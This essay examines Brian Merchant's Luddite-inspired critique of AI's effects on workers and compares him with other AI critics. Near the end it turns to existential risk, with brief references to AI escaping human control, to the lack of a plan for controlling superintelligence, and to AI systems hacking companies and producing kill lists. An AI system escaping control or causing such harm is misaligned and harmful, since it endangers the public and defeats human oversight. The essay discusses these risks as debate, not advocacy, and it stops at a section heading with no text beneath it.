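# Brian Merchant among AI critics, and the main objections to his position

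## What Merchant argues about AI and work

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who writes about what automation does to working people. He wrote for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, where he co-founded a fiction section called Terraform. In 2017 he published *The One Device*, a history of the iPhone. The Los Angeles Times made him its technology columnist in January 2023 and laid him off a year later, when it cut more than a fifth of its newsroom. While there, he published *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke certain machines between 1811 and 1816 in disputes over pay, quality and working conditions. Since February 2025 he has worked full time on a newsletter of the same name.

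Merchant told the podcast host Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, that he uses the history of industrial automation as a framework for AI, which he regards as the latest surge of automation handed down from Silicon Valley. On this Luddite reading of AI, who controls the technology at work and who gains from it matter more than how powerful it is.

### Four premises

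Bateman and Merchant (2026), in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, go through most of the argument in a July podcast for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank where Jon Bateman works on technology policy. Merchant does not number his premises there, but the reasoning comes down to four:

1. The Luddites understood machines. They opposed the terms on which factory owners used them.
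2. A machine can displace a worker without doing the job better. It only has to be cheap enough for management to use.
3. Employers now use AI as leverage over wages, effort and organising.
4. Workers therefore need a democratic say over how AI enters their workplaces.

Merchant's demand for a democratic say depends not only on his other claims but also on his assumption that people ought to have a voice in the conditions of their own work. Without that assumption, someone could agree that employers use AI to hold down wages and still prefer to let them do so, then tax the gains and compensate the losers.

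The word "Luddite" now means a person who fears or fails to understand technology. Merchant thinks that meaning suited the state and the factory owners, who could dismiss their opponents as fools. By his account, the cloth workers known as Luddites had used machinery for generations. They worked at home or in small shops, set their own hours and modified their own equipment. Laws that favored them required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards for the goods, but factory owners ignored these rules, arguing that times had changed. When the workers asked Parliament to enforce the rules, and to add a minimum wage and a ban on paying people in goods, Parliament repealed the rules instead. Merchant likens the owners to Uber, which critics accuse of getting ahead by acting as if taxi regulations did not apply to it.

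Merchant's account is partisan. He says of the home workers, "They had nice lives," but a rule that protects a trained knitter also shuts out an untrained one. His premise, though, depends only on the narrower claim that people who earned their living from machines were not afraid of machinery as such. Their demands to Parliament, which concerned pay, training and quality, fit that claim well.

### Cheap enough to use

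Merchant's best illustration of the second premise is the wide frame, an adaptation of the stocking frame. Makers who took pride in their trade used the stocking frame to knit each stocking in one piece. The wide frame let a worker quickly make two pieces of cloth and stitch them together. The seam was weak, so the stockings fell apart sooner. But output rose, and less skilled people could do the work because nobody had to form the whole garment on the frame any more.

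According to Merchant, the wide frame was no great technical advance and its product was plainly worse, but it still displaced skilled knitters because it made money for the owner. An owner profits from a worse machine if it saves more per pair than buyers knock off the price for a bad seam, so quality matters only as far as buyers notice it and care.

Merchant returns to translation as his modern case. Agencies, which stand between clients and freelancers, were using software to push down rates well before ChatGPT. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) describes how agencies first introduced translation memory tools, programs that suggest wording from a stock of past translations. Translators initially found them convenient. Later the agencies made the tools compulsory and cut the rate per word, arguing that the work now went faster, and translators learned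 to settle for "good enough". Lee points out in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* that whether software could do the job was a practical question for translators years before other office workers began to ask it.

Many agencies then stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. They now run the text through a machine and send the result to a freelancer to check and correct, which is called machine translation post-editing. They expect this to take much less time and have slashed their rates to match. Merchant calls this classic deskilling, which means breaking skilled work into simpler tasks so that cheaper or more replaceable workers can do it. Management can say that correcting a text takes less skill than writing one, and pay less for it.

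The parallel with the wide frame is close but not exact, because a less skilled worker could run a wide frame, while someone correcting a machine's Czech subtitles still has to know English and Czech. The agencies in the Financial Times piece give this work to freelance translators. So at least part of the fall in pay probably reflects the translators' weak bargaining position rather than a drop in the skill required. That is evidence for Merchant's third premise as much as for his second.

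Bateman raised the customer's side, pointing out that interpreters are expensive, hard to schedule and quick to tire, and that he would be delighted by a good live translation device. Merchant did not dispute this. He uses Google Translate in France, and in Japan he has admired software that translates the buttons on ramen machines. Few tourists ever hired an interpreter for this, so he counts it as a new market and welcomes it. In his view, conflict begins when the tool enters a market where people already make a living. He told Bateman he does not know how to get the benefit without the damage.

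### AI as leverage

Merchant's third premise is that employers can use the threat of AI as leverage in every negotiation with workers, even if they replace no one. A manager can mention it when staff ask for a raise or talk of forming a union, or to get them to work faster. Merchant also told Hayes that a company may try to automate a job, find that the software can't do it well enough, and hire people back on contract for less.

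The chatbot was a good demonstration, but Merchant thinks the prospect of replacing labour is what attracted investors from the start. He cites the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which names artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the company's goal, and he paraphrases its definition of AGI as something that will replace most meaningful work. The charter itself defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The two definitions differ, though an investor could understandably take the charter's to imply replacing workers.

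In *Why office workers are turning against AI*, Merchant (2026) cites data from Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. Glassdoor's economist found that mentions of AI in reviews rose 240% between May 2025 and May 2026. The share of these mentions that were positive fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, when 53% were negative. Directors and more senior people were the most favourable, while 98% of mentions by insurance claims adjusters were negative. The most common complaint was fear of replacement, at 20%, followed by resentment at having tools forced on people, at 14%. Merchant concludes that how workers feel about AI probably depends on how much power they have at work.

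The figures suit that conclusion without establishing it. Software engineers and recruiters also leaned positive, and most of them are not bosses, so some workers may simply have found a tool that helps. And 9% of the criticisms were that the employer was moving too slowly on AI. Merchant adds a second explanation that seems to me at least as good as the first, 

which is accountability. Nobody disciplines an executive over a slip in an AI-written memo, whereas an accountant or a customer service worker answers for every mistake in the work, including the software's.

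### "AI Killed My Job"

Merchant distrusts judging AI at work by what chief executives say. In the AI Now Institute's *How AI Adoption Is Sitting With Workers*, he warns of a wide gap between their forecasts and what actually happens in workplaces. He is a journalist-in-residence at the institute, which researches AI policy. To narrow the gap, he asks workers to send him their stories and publishes them as a series, *AI Killed My Job*, in a newsletter with more than 45,000 subscribers.

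Merchant's series covers one trade at a time. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) lists tech workers, translators and artists as its earlier subjects in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*. He also describes the December 2025 instalment, in which 12 copywriters say how AI tools wrecked their careers. One of them went from running a business that employed other people to being "relegated to someone who edits AI". In the translators' instalment, Merchant reported plummeting rates, dwindling work and people thinking of leaving the field.

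The workers who write to Merchant describe other harms besides losing their jobs. Illustrators told him they lost the unglamorous commissions first. Magazine and book covers seldom pay enough to live on, so many illustrators also drew for advertising agencies and for companies' internal presentations, where an AI picture 60 or 70% as good as theirs will do because no outsider sees it. Programmers who used to write code they were proud of now supervise what AI writes, and enjoy their work less. Many people, especially in technology companies, resent being ordered to use AI on tasks where they see no benefit.

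Merchant told Bateman that he had talked to hundreds of workers, and he conceded that the sample is "a little bit self selecting". The selection is stronger than that, because a series with this title attracts people whom AI has hurt, and a copywriter whose income doubled has little reason to write in. The letters therefore cannot show how common such losses are, and a freelancer cannot always tell whether a client left because of AI or because of a bad year. But the letters can show how the damage happens, including which commissions go first and what the replacement work pays. The Financial Times' account of subtitling agrees with his translators on those points.

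### AI washing

*AI washing* means blaming AI for layoffs that a company wanted for other reasons. Merchant credits the term to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, quotes Altman's remark of February 2026 that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", though Altman said there was also some real displacement. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, told Rogelberg's magazine that companies could blame AI for thinner margins when they had in fact misjudged cautious consumers and geopolitical tension.

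Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI caused a particular layoff, because the company would give the same public explanation either way. When the payments company Block dismissed nearly half its staff in early 2026, its co-founder Jack Dorsey said AI let the company do more with fewer people. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported his explanation alongside suspicions that this was ordinary cost-cutting attributed to AI.

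Counting the job cuts attributed to AI does not help much, because the counts depend on the reasons employers give, and any AI washing inflates the total. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which linked more than 180,000 job losses to AI between May 2023 and August 2026, 112,000 of them in 2026. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that labour data did not support the employers' explanations. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) notes that some companies were cutting jobs anyway. This is roughly what Merchant would expect, since he thinks the question to ask about automation has always been what it allows management to justify.

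Statistics that do not rely on employers' explanations are mixed. Rogelberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab, using a federal household survey, found no significant change up to March 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed. But Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed jobs. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford payroll research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fields fell 16% in just over a year. These findings can all be true, since a sharp loss in one small age group may barely change the national figures.

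However, one of the Stanford findings fits Merchant's argument poorly. In Brynjolfsson's study, employment among most experienced workers held steady or grew. If employers were mainly using AI to replace skilled people with lower-paid beginners, the beginners should be doing well. Deskilling describes translation better than the situation of the young office workers in the study, who seem to be losing the simple tasks that people used to start their careers with.

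### How useful he thinks AI is

Bateman suggested that if AI disappoints and turns out to be mostly an excuse, the wave of cuts would end fairly soon. Merchant replied that he would not call AI useless. He granted that it can write decent, rote code, but said someone still has to check the output, and a company has to weigh the cost of the tool against the errors and security holes it may introduce. "Rote" understates the abilities of the best systems of late 2026, which often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

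He told Bateman that in ten years AI could be a foundation of the average corporate office or something more peripheral. Much depends on how many errors customers will tolerate and on what the service costs once investors stop subsidising it. He points again to Uber, which had enough venture capital to go without profit for ten years while it squeezed out competitors. Until AI companies have to charge what their products cost to run, nobody can tell which uses are economical.

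He is more definite about the present. Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, writes that instead of replacing tens of millions of workers, AI is "mostly making them miserable". He notes that executives' predictions of mass unemployment help sell automation to managers. Merchant (2026), in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, is similarly suspicious of their warnings about human extinction and suggests that some may be "doom marketing".

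His second premise and his open question are somewhat harder to reconcile than he implies. A crude tool can halve a translator's income, and in that case the technology's power does not matter. But whether AI ends up at the centre or the edge of office work depends a good deal on what it can do, and so does the number of people who will need the protection he wants.

### A say over its use

That protection is the fourth premise. Merchant told Bateman that the outcome depends on how much democratic control workers have over a technology and how it is introduced. He calls this path between refusal and surrender a "third road", and admits that he has not written the manifesto. In the short term he wants more workplaces to have unions, because union contracts are the best arrangements he has seen so far. His example is the PEN Guild, a journalists' union whose contract requires management to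 notify members and deliberate with them before it introduces AI that would seriously affect their work. By his account, management broke the agreement and the dispute went to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such complaints. He called the process less than ideal, "but it is a mechanism".

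## How Merchant compares with Bender, Gebru, Zitron, Marx and Doctorow

Five other critics of the AI industry are often on Merchant's side: the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron, the podcaster Paris Marx and the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow. They broadly agree that technology companies oversell their products. They differ over whether the technology works, what drives the industry and what anyone should do about it. Merchant would start with a union contract, for example, but not all of the others would. Whether the technology works matters most here, because some of their arguments are much weaker if the products are good, while Merchant's mostly still holds.

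### Bender on what language models are

Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, holds that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. She distinguishes the form of a language, its marks and sounds, from the things and intentions that speakers use it to convey. A language model's training text contains only form, so nothing in it connects the words to anything outside the text, however well the model predicts the next word.

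In 2020 she and the linguist Alexander Koller illustrated this with an octopus that taps a cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear chases the other person, who has some sticks and asks how to use them in self-defence. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

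In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still describes language models as "modeling the distribution of word forms in text" and repeatedly producing likely next words. She suggests that testers who believe they see reasoning may be misreading this process. High benchmark scores do not persuade her, because a benchmark is a finite set of questions and she thinks a good score supports a claim about a general ability only if someone can explain how the system gets the answers right.

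She also denies that "artificial intelligence" names a coherent technology. She says it was a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and his colleagues used in the 1950s to sell a funder on a mix of research projects. The label now covers protein-shape prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots, which makes it look as if a single flexible learning system did all of this. She is right about protein-shape prediction and face matching, but her point is weaker for language models, since the same chatbot can now translate, write code and do mathematics.

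*The AI Con* (2025), which Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, comes closer to Merchant. According to the podcast Voices of VR, the book presents AI as an automation technology designed to consolidate power. But its practical advice is stricter than his. The Tech Policy Lab at Bender's university says she and Hanna want a hard line against wide use of AI because of the harm it does to the environment, employment and society. They recommend "strategic refusal", which means declining when companies ask people to supply data for these systems or use their output. They also defend ridicule as a way to keep the industry's claims in check, a case they made in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*.

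In December 2024, Merchant joined Bender and Hanna on their podcast to read through and ridicule the admiring press coverage of OpenAI's launch nine years earlier (Bender and Hanna, 2024, episode 46, *AGI Funny Business (Model), with Brian Merchant*). He had just written a report for the AI Now Institute on AGI as a business model. He explained the launch partly as Elon Musk's hedge against Google, after Musk had fallen out with one of Google's founders. OpenAI's founders had said that many small AIs would keep one all-powerful AI in check, and Merchant took the all-powerful one to be Google. The three hardly disagreed, but their interests were different. Bender recalled having to tell colleagues, once language models were taking over her field, that the models did not understand anything, while Merchant kept returning to who wanted money from whom.

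That difference has become more important as the systems have improved. If a model does a job reliably, Bender has much less reason to call the product a con, though her objections to its social harms remain. Merchant's argument is mostly unaffected, because a machine that translates well gives an agency even more leverage over translators. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, grants that "the technology is sophisticated, sure" and says the danger comes from the people and corporations that deploy it. His position is much easier to defend now that AI is solving mathematical problems that stumped researchers for decades.

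Some of Merchant's criticism depends on how well the technology works. He told Hayes that Google's AI-written search answers are wrong about 10% of the time, and he treats this as a main reason to object to them. That objection would weaken if the error rate fell. He also says Google takes writers' work, turns it into an answer on its own page and sells advertisements beneath it. Perfect accuracy wouldn't resolve this complaint, because the answers would still take just as many readers away from the writers.

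### Gebru on who pays for the research

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) reports that Google fired her for a paper warning that large language models are expensive, harm the environment and tend to promote racism. Google maintained that she had resigned. She wrote the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), with Bender and others. A stochastic parrot is a system that strings together likely words without reference to meaning.

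Half of that paper's argument holds even if the phrase is wrong. Gebru points out that models learn from an internet that "represents hegemonic views", and calls Wikipedia overwhelmingly Western and male. A fluent model trained on skewed text could do more harm than a clumsy one because people are more likely to believe it.

Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and turned to the beliefs behind AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI through a family of futurist movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue on engineering grounds, independent of this history, that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it is for.

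Gebru's statements in autumn 2026 were mostly about power. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an October interview after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she accused technology leaders of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She considers claims of existential risk overblown and says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) introduces a November conversation in which she described technology executives' cult-like behaviour and said the data centres they are building aren't really necessary.

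Merchant shares Gebru's suspicion of marketing, but the two do not seem to have published any exchange. The nearest link between them is Hanna, DAIR's director of research, who joined Bender in interviewing Merchant.

Gebru and Merchant also want different things. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her field is "corporate-driven and sloppy", with researchers neglecting basics such as not testing a model on its own training data. She wants research funding to come from outside corporations and the military. Her example of a better approach is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving a language. Merchant mostly focuses on AI once it reaches the workplace and asks who gets to decide about it. His union contract would not change who paid for a model or what text it learned from. But Gebru's remedy would not stop an agency from using a translation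 tool to cut its rates, even if a public-spirited laboratory had built the tool.

### Zitron and the bubble

Zitron writes a newsletter about the finances of AI companies and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. A WIRED profile, excerpted by Longreads (2025), quotes him as writing, "I do not think this is a real industry." He believes the business would disappear if venture capitalists stopped funding it. When the radio programme *On the Media* asked how he could be so certain of a collapse, he answered, "I feel it in my soul." According to the WIRED profile, he also earns part of his living as a publicist for AI companies. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron (2025) described a "pseudo-industry" in which everybody loses money except consultancies and the chipmaker Nvidia.

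Doctorow summarizes the financial case in *Three more AI psychoses*, an essay on his blog, Pluralistic. He begins by explaining why technology companies need a boom. Investors pay a high price for each dollar a growing company earns, so the company can use its shares to buy rivals and pay staff. When growth slows, the shares lose value, and so does the executives' pay. A firm like Google, which already has about 90% of the search market, therefore has to keep pointing to some new market it is about to capture, and AI is the latest.

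By Doctorow's figures, AI has lost $600 billion to $700 billion, while all the AI companies together claim at most $60 billion a year in revenue. He says their data centres and chips last two or three years, though the companies assume five in their accounts. Even over five years, that revenue would total at most $300 billion, no more than half of what has already been lost, before operating costs. The web also lost money for years, but Doctorow says each new user reduced its losses, whereas each AI user adds to the AI companies' losses.

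The calculation assumes that revenue stays flat and that answering a query keeps costing more than it earns. Growth or cheaper computing could change either, and forecasts of this kind have a poor record so far. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* says Zitron first made the bubble case in March 2024. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, checks his suggestion that the tech giants turned to AI in desperation because their main businesses were dying. Alphabet, Google's parent, increased its revenue from $307 billion in 2023 to $403 billion in 2025 and its profit from $84 billion to $129 billion. Both grew even faster in the first half of 2026, and Microsoft's grew as well. These totals include everything the companies sell, so they do not show that AI pays for itself, but they are strong evidence against the idea of desperation.

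Merchant sees some merit in the claim that AI is a bubble. In WIRED's *The 4 Things You Need for a Tech Bubble*, he tested AI against a framework that the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch drew from earlier manias. Its four factors are uncertainty about how a technology will make money, companies whose fortunes depend entirely on that technology, inexperienced investors, and a widely believed story about the future. In July 2026 he told Bateman and Merchant's listeners that the enthusiasm for imposing AI on staff might be fading, since some companies had found that their spending on it was out of control.

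Merchant's argument does not depend on the bubble bursting. If it did burst, AI prices would probably rise, some uses would stop making financial sense, and some of the lost work might come back, but much of it would not. Translation agencies were cutting rates with older software long before the boom, and an employer who has moved staff onto freelance contracts has no obligation to move them back. If the bubble never bursts, Zitron is wrong and Merchant's warning about leverage becomes more urgent. A crash would change the number of workers affected and settle the question, which Merchant leaves open, of what AI really costs.

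The personal connection between Merchant and Zitron is slight. Merchant's podcast with Marx recommends Zitron's *Better Offline*, and Merchant and Zitron have both been guests on Bateman's programme, Zitron eight months earlier (Bateman and Zitron, 2025, *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*).

### Marx and the reach of big technology companies

Marx is Merchant's closest collaborator among the five. The Nation's *Paris Marx* lists Marx's podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, newsletter *Disconnect* and book *Hyperscale*, which is about the data empires of the largest technology companies. The podcast's notes give its goal as "inspiring people to demand better tech and a better world".

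Merchant and Claire Evans discussed the anthology that grew out of Terraform in Tech Won't Save Us' *Science Fiction As Tech Criticism*. He returned to the podcast for *Will AI Kill Your Job?*, about how bosses use AI to cut jobs and make the remaining ones worse, and pointed listeners to the National Writers Union and a group called Translators Against the Machine. In November 2024, he and Marx started a weekly news podcast, *System Crash*, for which MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast System Crash* lists 39 entries. Their joint description on System Crash's page, "All this high tech, and our quality of life is getting lower," is the closest they come to a shared thesis.

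It is hard to find a claim on which Merchant and Marx disagree, but they differ in the range of subjects they cover. In October 2026, Marx's subjects included the inside of a data centre and the licence-plate cameras that police misuse, which affect residents and drivers whether or not AI threatens their jobs. A clause in a union contract would not help a town that would have to share its water with a data centre.

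Merchant has been moving in the same direction. He told Hayes that the opposition to data centres may be one of the most exciting current political movements, because it brings cattle ranchers, environmentalists, students and union members to the same council meetings. Critics call these alliances self-interested and doubt they will outlast a single project, but Merchant hopes they will. He applies his account of the factory owners to these local disputes, in which he sees people with a stake in a place discovering that a powerful company wants its resources and offers next to nothing in return.

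### Doctorow and the reverse centaur

Doctorow's main idea is the closest to Merchant's. Salon (2026) quotes his definition of a centaur as "a person who is assisted by a machine". A reverse centaur is a worker who serves the machine. Doctorow's example is an automated soldering machine. A hobbyist who buys one for repairs too fine for human hands is a centaur. A factory owner who buys a row of the same machines, dismisses most of the staff and sets the line to the fastest pace the rest can bear turns the remaining workers into reverse centaurs. Similarly, a translator might choose to consult a piece of software, or an agency might pay her a reduced rate to correct the same software's output.

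He therefore thinks a chatbot's inability to do someone's job matters less than a salesman's ability to "convince your boss to fire you" and buy the chatbot anyway. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that AI companies promise investors that the boss will keep half of the dismissed worker's salary and pay the other half to the AI company. *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026) introduces his book of the same name with his argument that the investment bubble and the new arrangements of work matter more than what AI can do.

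This is nearly Merchant's point about the wide frame, but Doctorow adds a prediction that Merchant avoids. He expects the replacement to fail, with what he calls catastrophic consequences for the companies that try it. The stocking-makers Merchant describes, however, lost their living to a machine whose inferior goods still sold.

Merchant and Doctorow have long helped each other's work. Doctorow's review on Pluralistic, *Brian Merchant's "Blood In the Machine"*, calls the book "the definitive history of the Luddites". In an earlier post, Doctorow said that much of his writing now opens with the Luddites, and he compared their seven-year apprenticeship to a master's degree in engineering from MIT. Reletter's directory entry *Blood in the Machine* lists Doctorow among the writers of Merchant's newsletter. Merchant uses Doctorow's word "enshittification", which means companies making their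 products worse in pursuit of profit, to describe what Google has done to search.

### Doctorow's quarrel with other critics

In *Three more AI psychoses*, Doctorow also criticizes his own side. He describes three delusions about AI: investors believe it will repay them, bosses believe it will free them from their workers, and critics believe it is an abnormally terrible technology. He calls the critics' delusion a kind of "criti-hype", criticism that repeats a company's boasts as accusations. The bubble depends on people thinking AI is exceptional, so critics who call it exceptionally evil help keep money coming in.

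Doctorow instead sees AI as a normal technology with unpleasant but normal founders. Skilled programmers he knows use it as one more plug-in, and he thinks it is "nuts to deny the experiences these people are having". He blames the environmental damage on the bubble, arguing that few people would worry about the water and power used by a couple of large research machines. On Pluralistic (2026), he even defends scraping, the mass copying of web pages that AI companies use for training, because archives and search engines also depend on it.

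Doctorow directs this objection at a group of critics without naming anyone. Bender and Hanna's firm opposition to wide use of AI seems closest to the view he is criticising. They could answer that they are judging AI as it exists, and that companies aren't building the normal, modest version he describes. That answer is more convincing about data centres than about a programmer who finds the tool useful.

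Most of the charge does not apply to Merchant, since he accepts that AI can write decent code and he enjoys his translation app. But he told Hayes that the logic of replacing labour "has been imbued in this technology from the beginning". Doctorow denies that a sales pitch to investors determines what a tool is good for, and Merchant's own history of the Luddites supports Doctorow. If the Luddites objected to the terms on which owners used machines, other terms were possible. Merchant could make a narrower claim that would still be enough for his purposes, that investors' expectations influence which products companies build and which managers buy them.

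Doctorow and Merchant may also disagree about who should decide what gets automated. Doctorow thinks the world is better when workers choose which parts of their jobs to automate, even if they sometimes choose badly. Merchant wants democratic control, which in practice means a contract that covers everyone. Suppose a union votes to keep out a tool that a third of its members like. Doctorow objects to outside critics overruling a skilled worker, but he does not say whether her colleagues may. Yet his favourite slogan, which Pennisi's *Errors, Not Hallucinations* quotes from the new book, is to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses", and workers seldom win such fights alone.

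The table gives each critic's main answer to the three questions.

| Critic | Does the technology work? | What drives the industry? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Well enough for employers to use it; how far it will go is open | The promise of replacing labour | Give workers a say, starting with unions |
| Bender | It produces likely words without understanding them | Hype that concentrates power | Refuse it and ridicule the claims |
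| Gebru | It is faulty and unreliable | AGI ideology, with corporate and military money | Fund independent research and small community projects |
| Zitron | Not well enough to pay its way | Speculative investment | He mainly predicts a collapse |
| Marx | Matters less than its effect on people's lives | The expansion of the largest companies | Get the public to demand better technology |
| Doctorow | As a tool, yes; as a replacement for workers, no | The need for a growth story, and bosses' wish to fire people | Pop the bubble, keep what is useful and fight bosses |

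## Does Merchant dismiss catastrophic risk?

Merchant flatly rejects the idea that AI poses an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. AI-safety writers, who think advanced AI could do this and argue for preventing it, consider his rejection his biggest mistake. His argument about wages can leave open how good AI will get, because even a crude program can cut a translator's pay. But he can't be sure that no future system will escape human control without assuming some limit on how capable AI will become.

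Merchant's criticism of the warnings mixes three claims: that they help the companies, that the people who make them don't believe them, and that the danger is unreal. The first doesn't imply either of the others. A man who sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglars, but he may share that fear, and the risk of burglary is real.

### Doom marketing

Merchant made the charge in *Afraid of AI?*, a March 2023 column for the Los Angeles Times. Sam Altman had just called himself "a little bit scared" of OpenAI's technology. Merchant asked why an executive would keep telling the public that his own product worried him, and answered that doing so sells the product. He argued that people want to try something that sounds dangerous. More importantly, he wrote, OpenAI would probably earn most of its money from large companies, whose managers can be persuaded to buy out of fear. The historian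 David Noble had found that many managers in the 1970s and 1980s bought factory automation mainly because they thought competitors would get it first, whether or not it was useful.

Noble's account of managers helps explain why OpenAI would publicise its own finding that about 19% of jobs had at least half their tasks exposed to language models, but it doesn't explain warnings of extinction nearly as well. A manager may buy software because a rival could use it to cut staff, but the risk that it might kill everyone is hardly a reason to buy it. Such warnings could still impress investors and governments, and Merchant's definition of "doom marketing" is now broad enough to include them. He describes it as companies using apocalyptic talk to convey the power of their technology to investors, partners, consumers and the state. Other writers took up the idea. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*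 puts the slogan "The paranoia is the marketing" beside a quotation from his column.

The 2023 column also hinted that the fear was an act. Merchant called it a "conflicted genius schtick" and argued that nobody who was genuinely worried would attach the product to a search engine open to billions of people. He conceded that the tools could do unsettling things and did not call the danger unreal, but he complained that talk of an all-powerful AGI hid nearer problems such as bias and the falling value of creative work. By 12 September 2026, he was telling readers that AI "will not exterminate the human race".

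### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, said senior employees were generally the most worried.

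Coxon also gave up money. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when he would have received any shares. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, though he had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. If a sceptic counts even that accusation as an advertisement for OpenAI's power, nothing a frightened researcher says could count against the theory that such warnings are promotion.

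In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) lists three predecessors to Coxon: Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%, and Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg warns against reading anything into the difference, because repetition alone can make a warning seem plausible, whether or not it is true.

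These resignations are strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is justified. People who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful are more likely to take jobs building it, so AI companies would have many worried employees even if the worry were mistaken. But those employees have worked with models the public hasn't seen, and Axios thinks it would be reckless to ignore them.

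Merchant's answer to Coxon hardly disputes that the industry's fear is sincere. He writes that people in the industry, from executives to junior researchers, have been obsessed with x-risk for years, and that they commonly put the risk at 10 to 25%. He once spent a long weekend among them at one of their main conferences and described it in *AI disagreements*, published in Blood in the Machine the week OpenAI released GPT-5. He now recommends that account as a guide to their "belief systems". On this view, the fear is part of the industry's culture and also happens to be good for business. This position is more defensible than the one he hinted at in 2023.

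A day later, though, Merchant asked Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor why the companies keep building if they really believe there is even a small chance of killing everyone. Klein and Taylor's book *End Times Fascism* is about apocalyptic politics in Silicon Valley and Washington. Coxon had already given Axios a plainer explanation. He said that pressure to race makes a company cut corners, and that what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI or China helps people inside justify continuing. A company can believe the risk is real and still keep building because it expects a less careful rival to build the same thing anyway. Noble found something similar among factory managers, so Merchant has little reason to reject this explanation.

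Merchant also thinks the alarm could strengthen the movement against big tech. In his view, Coxon's warning spread because people already distrusted the companies and had seen what AI was doing to jobs and what data centres cost. Lichtenberg's figures fit this view. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September two polls had found at least 71% of people opposed to having one nearby.

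Some of Merchant's allies are less relaxed about the extinction story. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the guest Nathalie Maréchal regretted that Senator Bernie Sanders had taken up the "doomers'" cause after years of focusing on labour. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the industry itself imposed the story, and he wants to challenge it. Merchant soon sounded more worried too, writing on 24 September in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) that the story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Both effects are possible, but he can't count on the helpful one. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Neither response is obviously good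 for the companies' sales.

### Who directed Claude Mythos 5?

Merchant denies the danger because, he argues, people are behind whatever AI does. He accepts that AI systems have hacked companies and produced kill lists for the government, but he says they did so because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them", not because the systems have all-powerful minds of their own.

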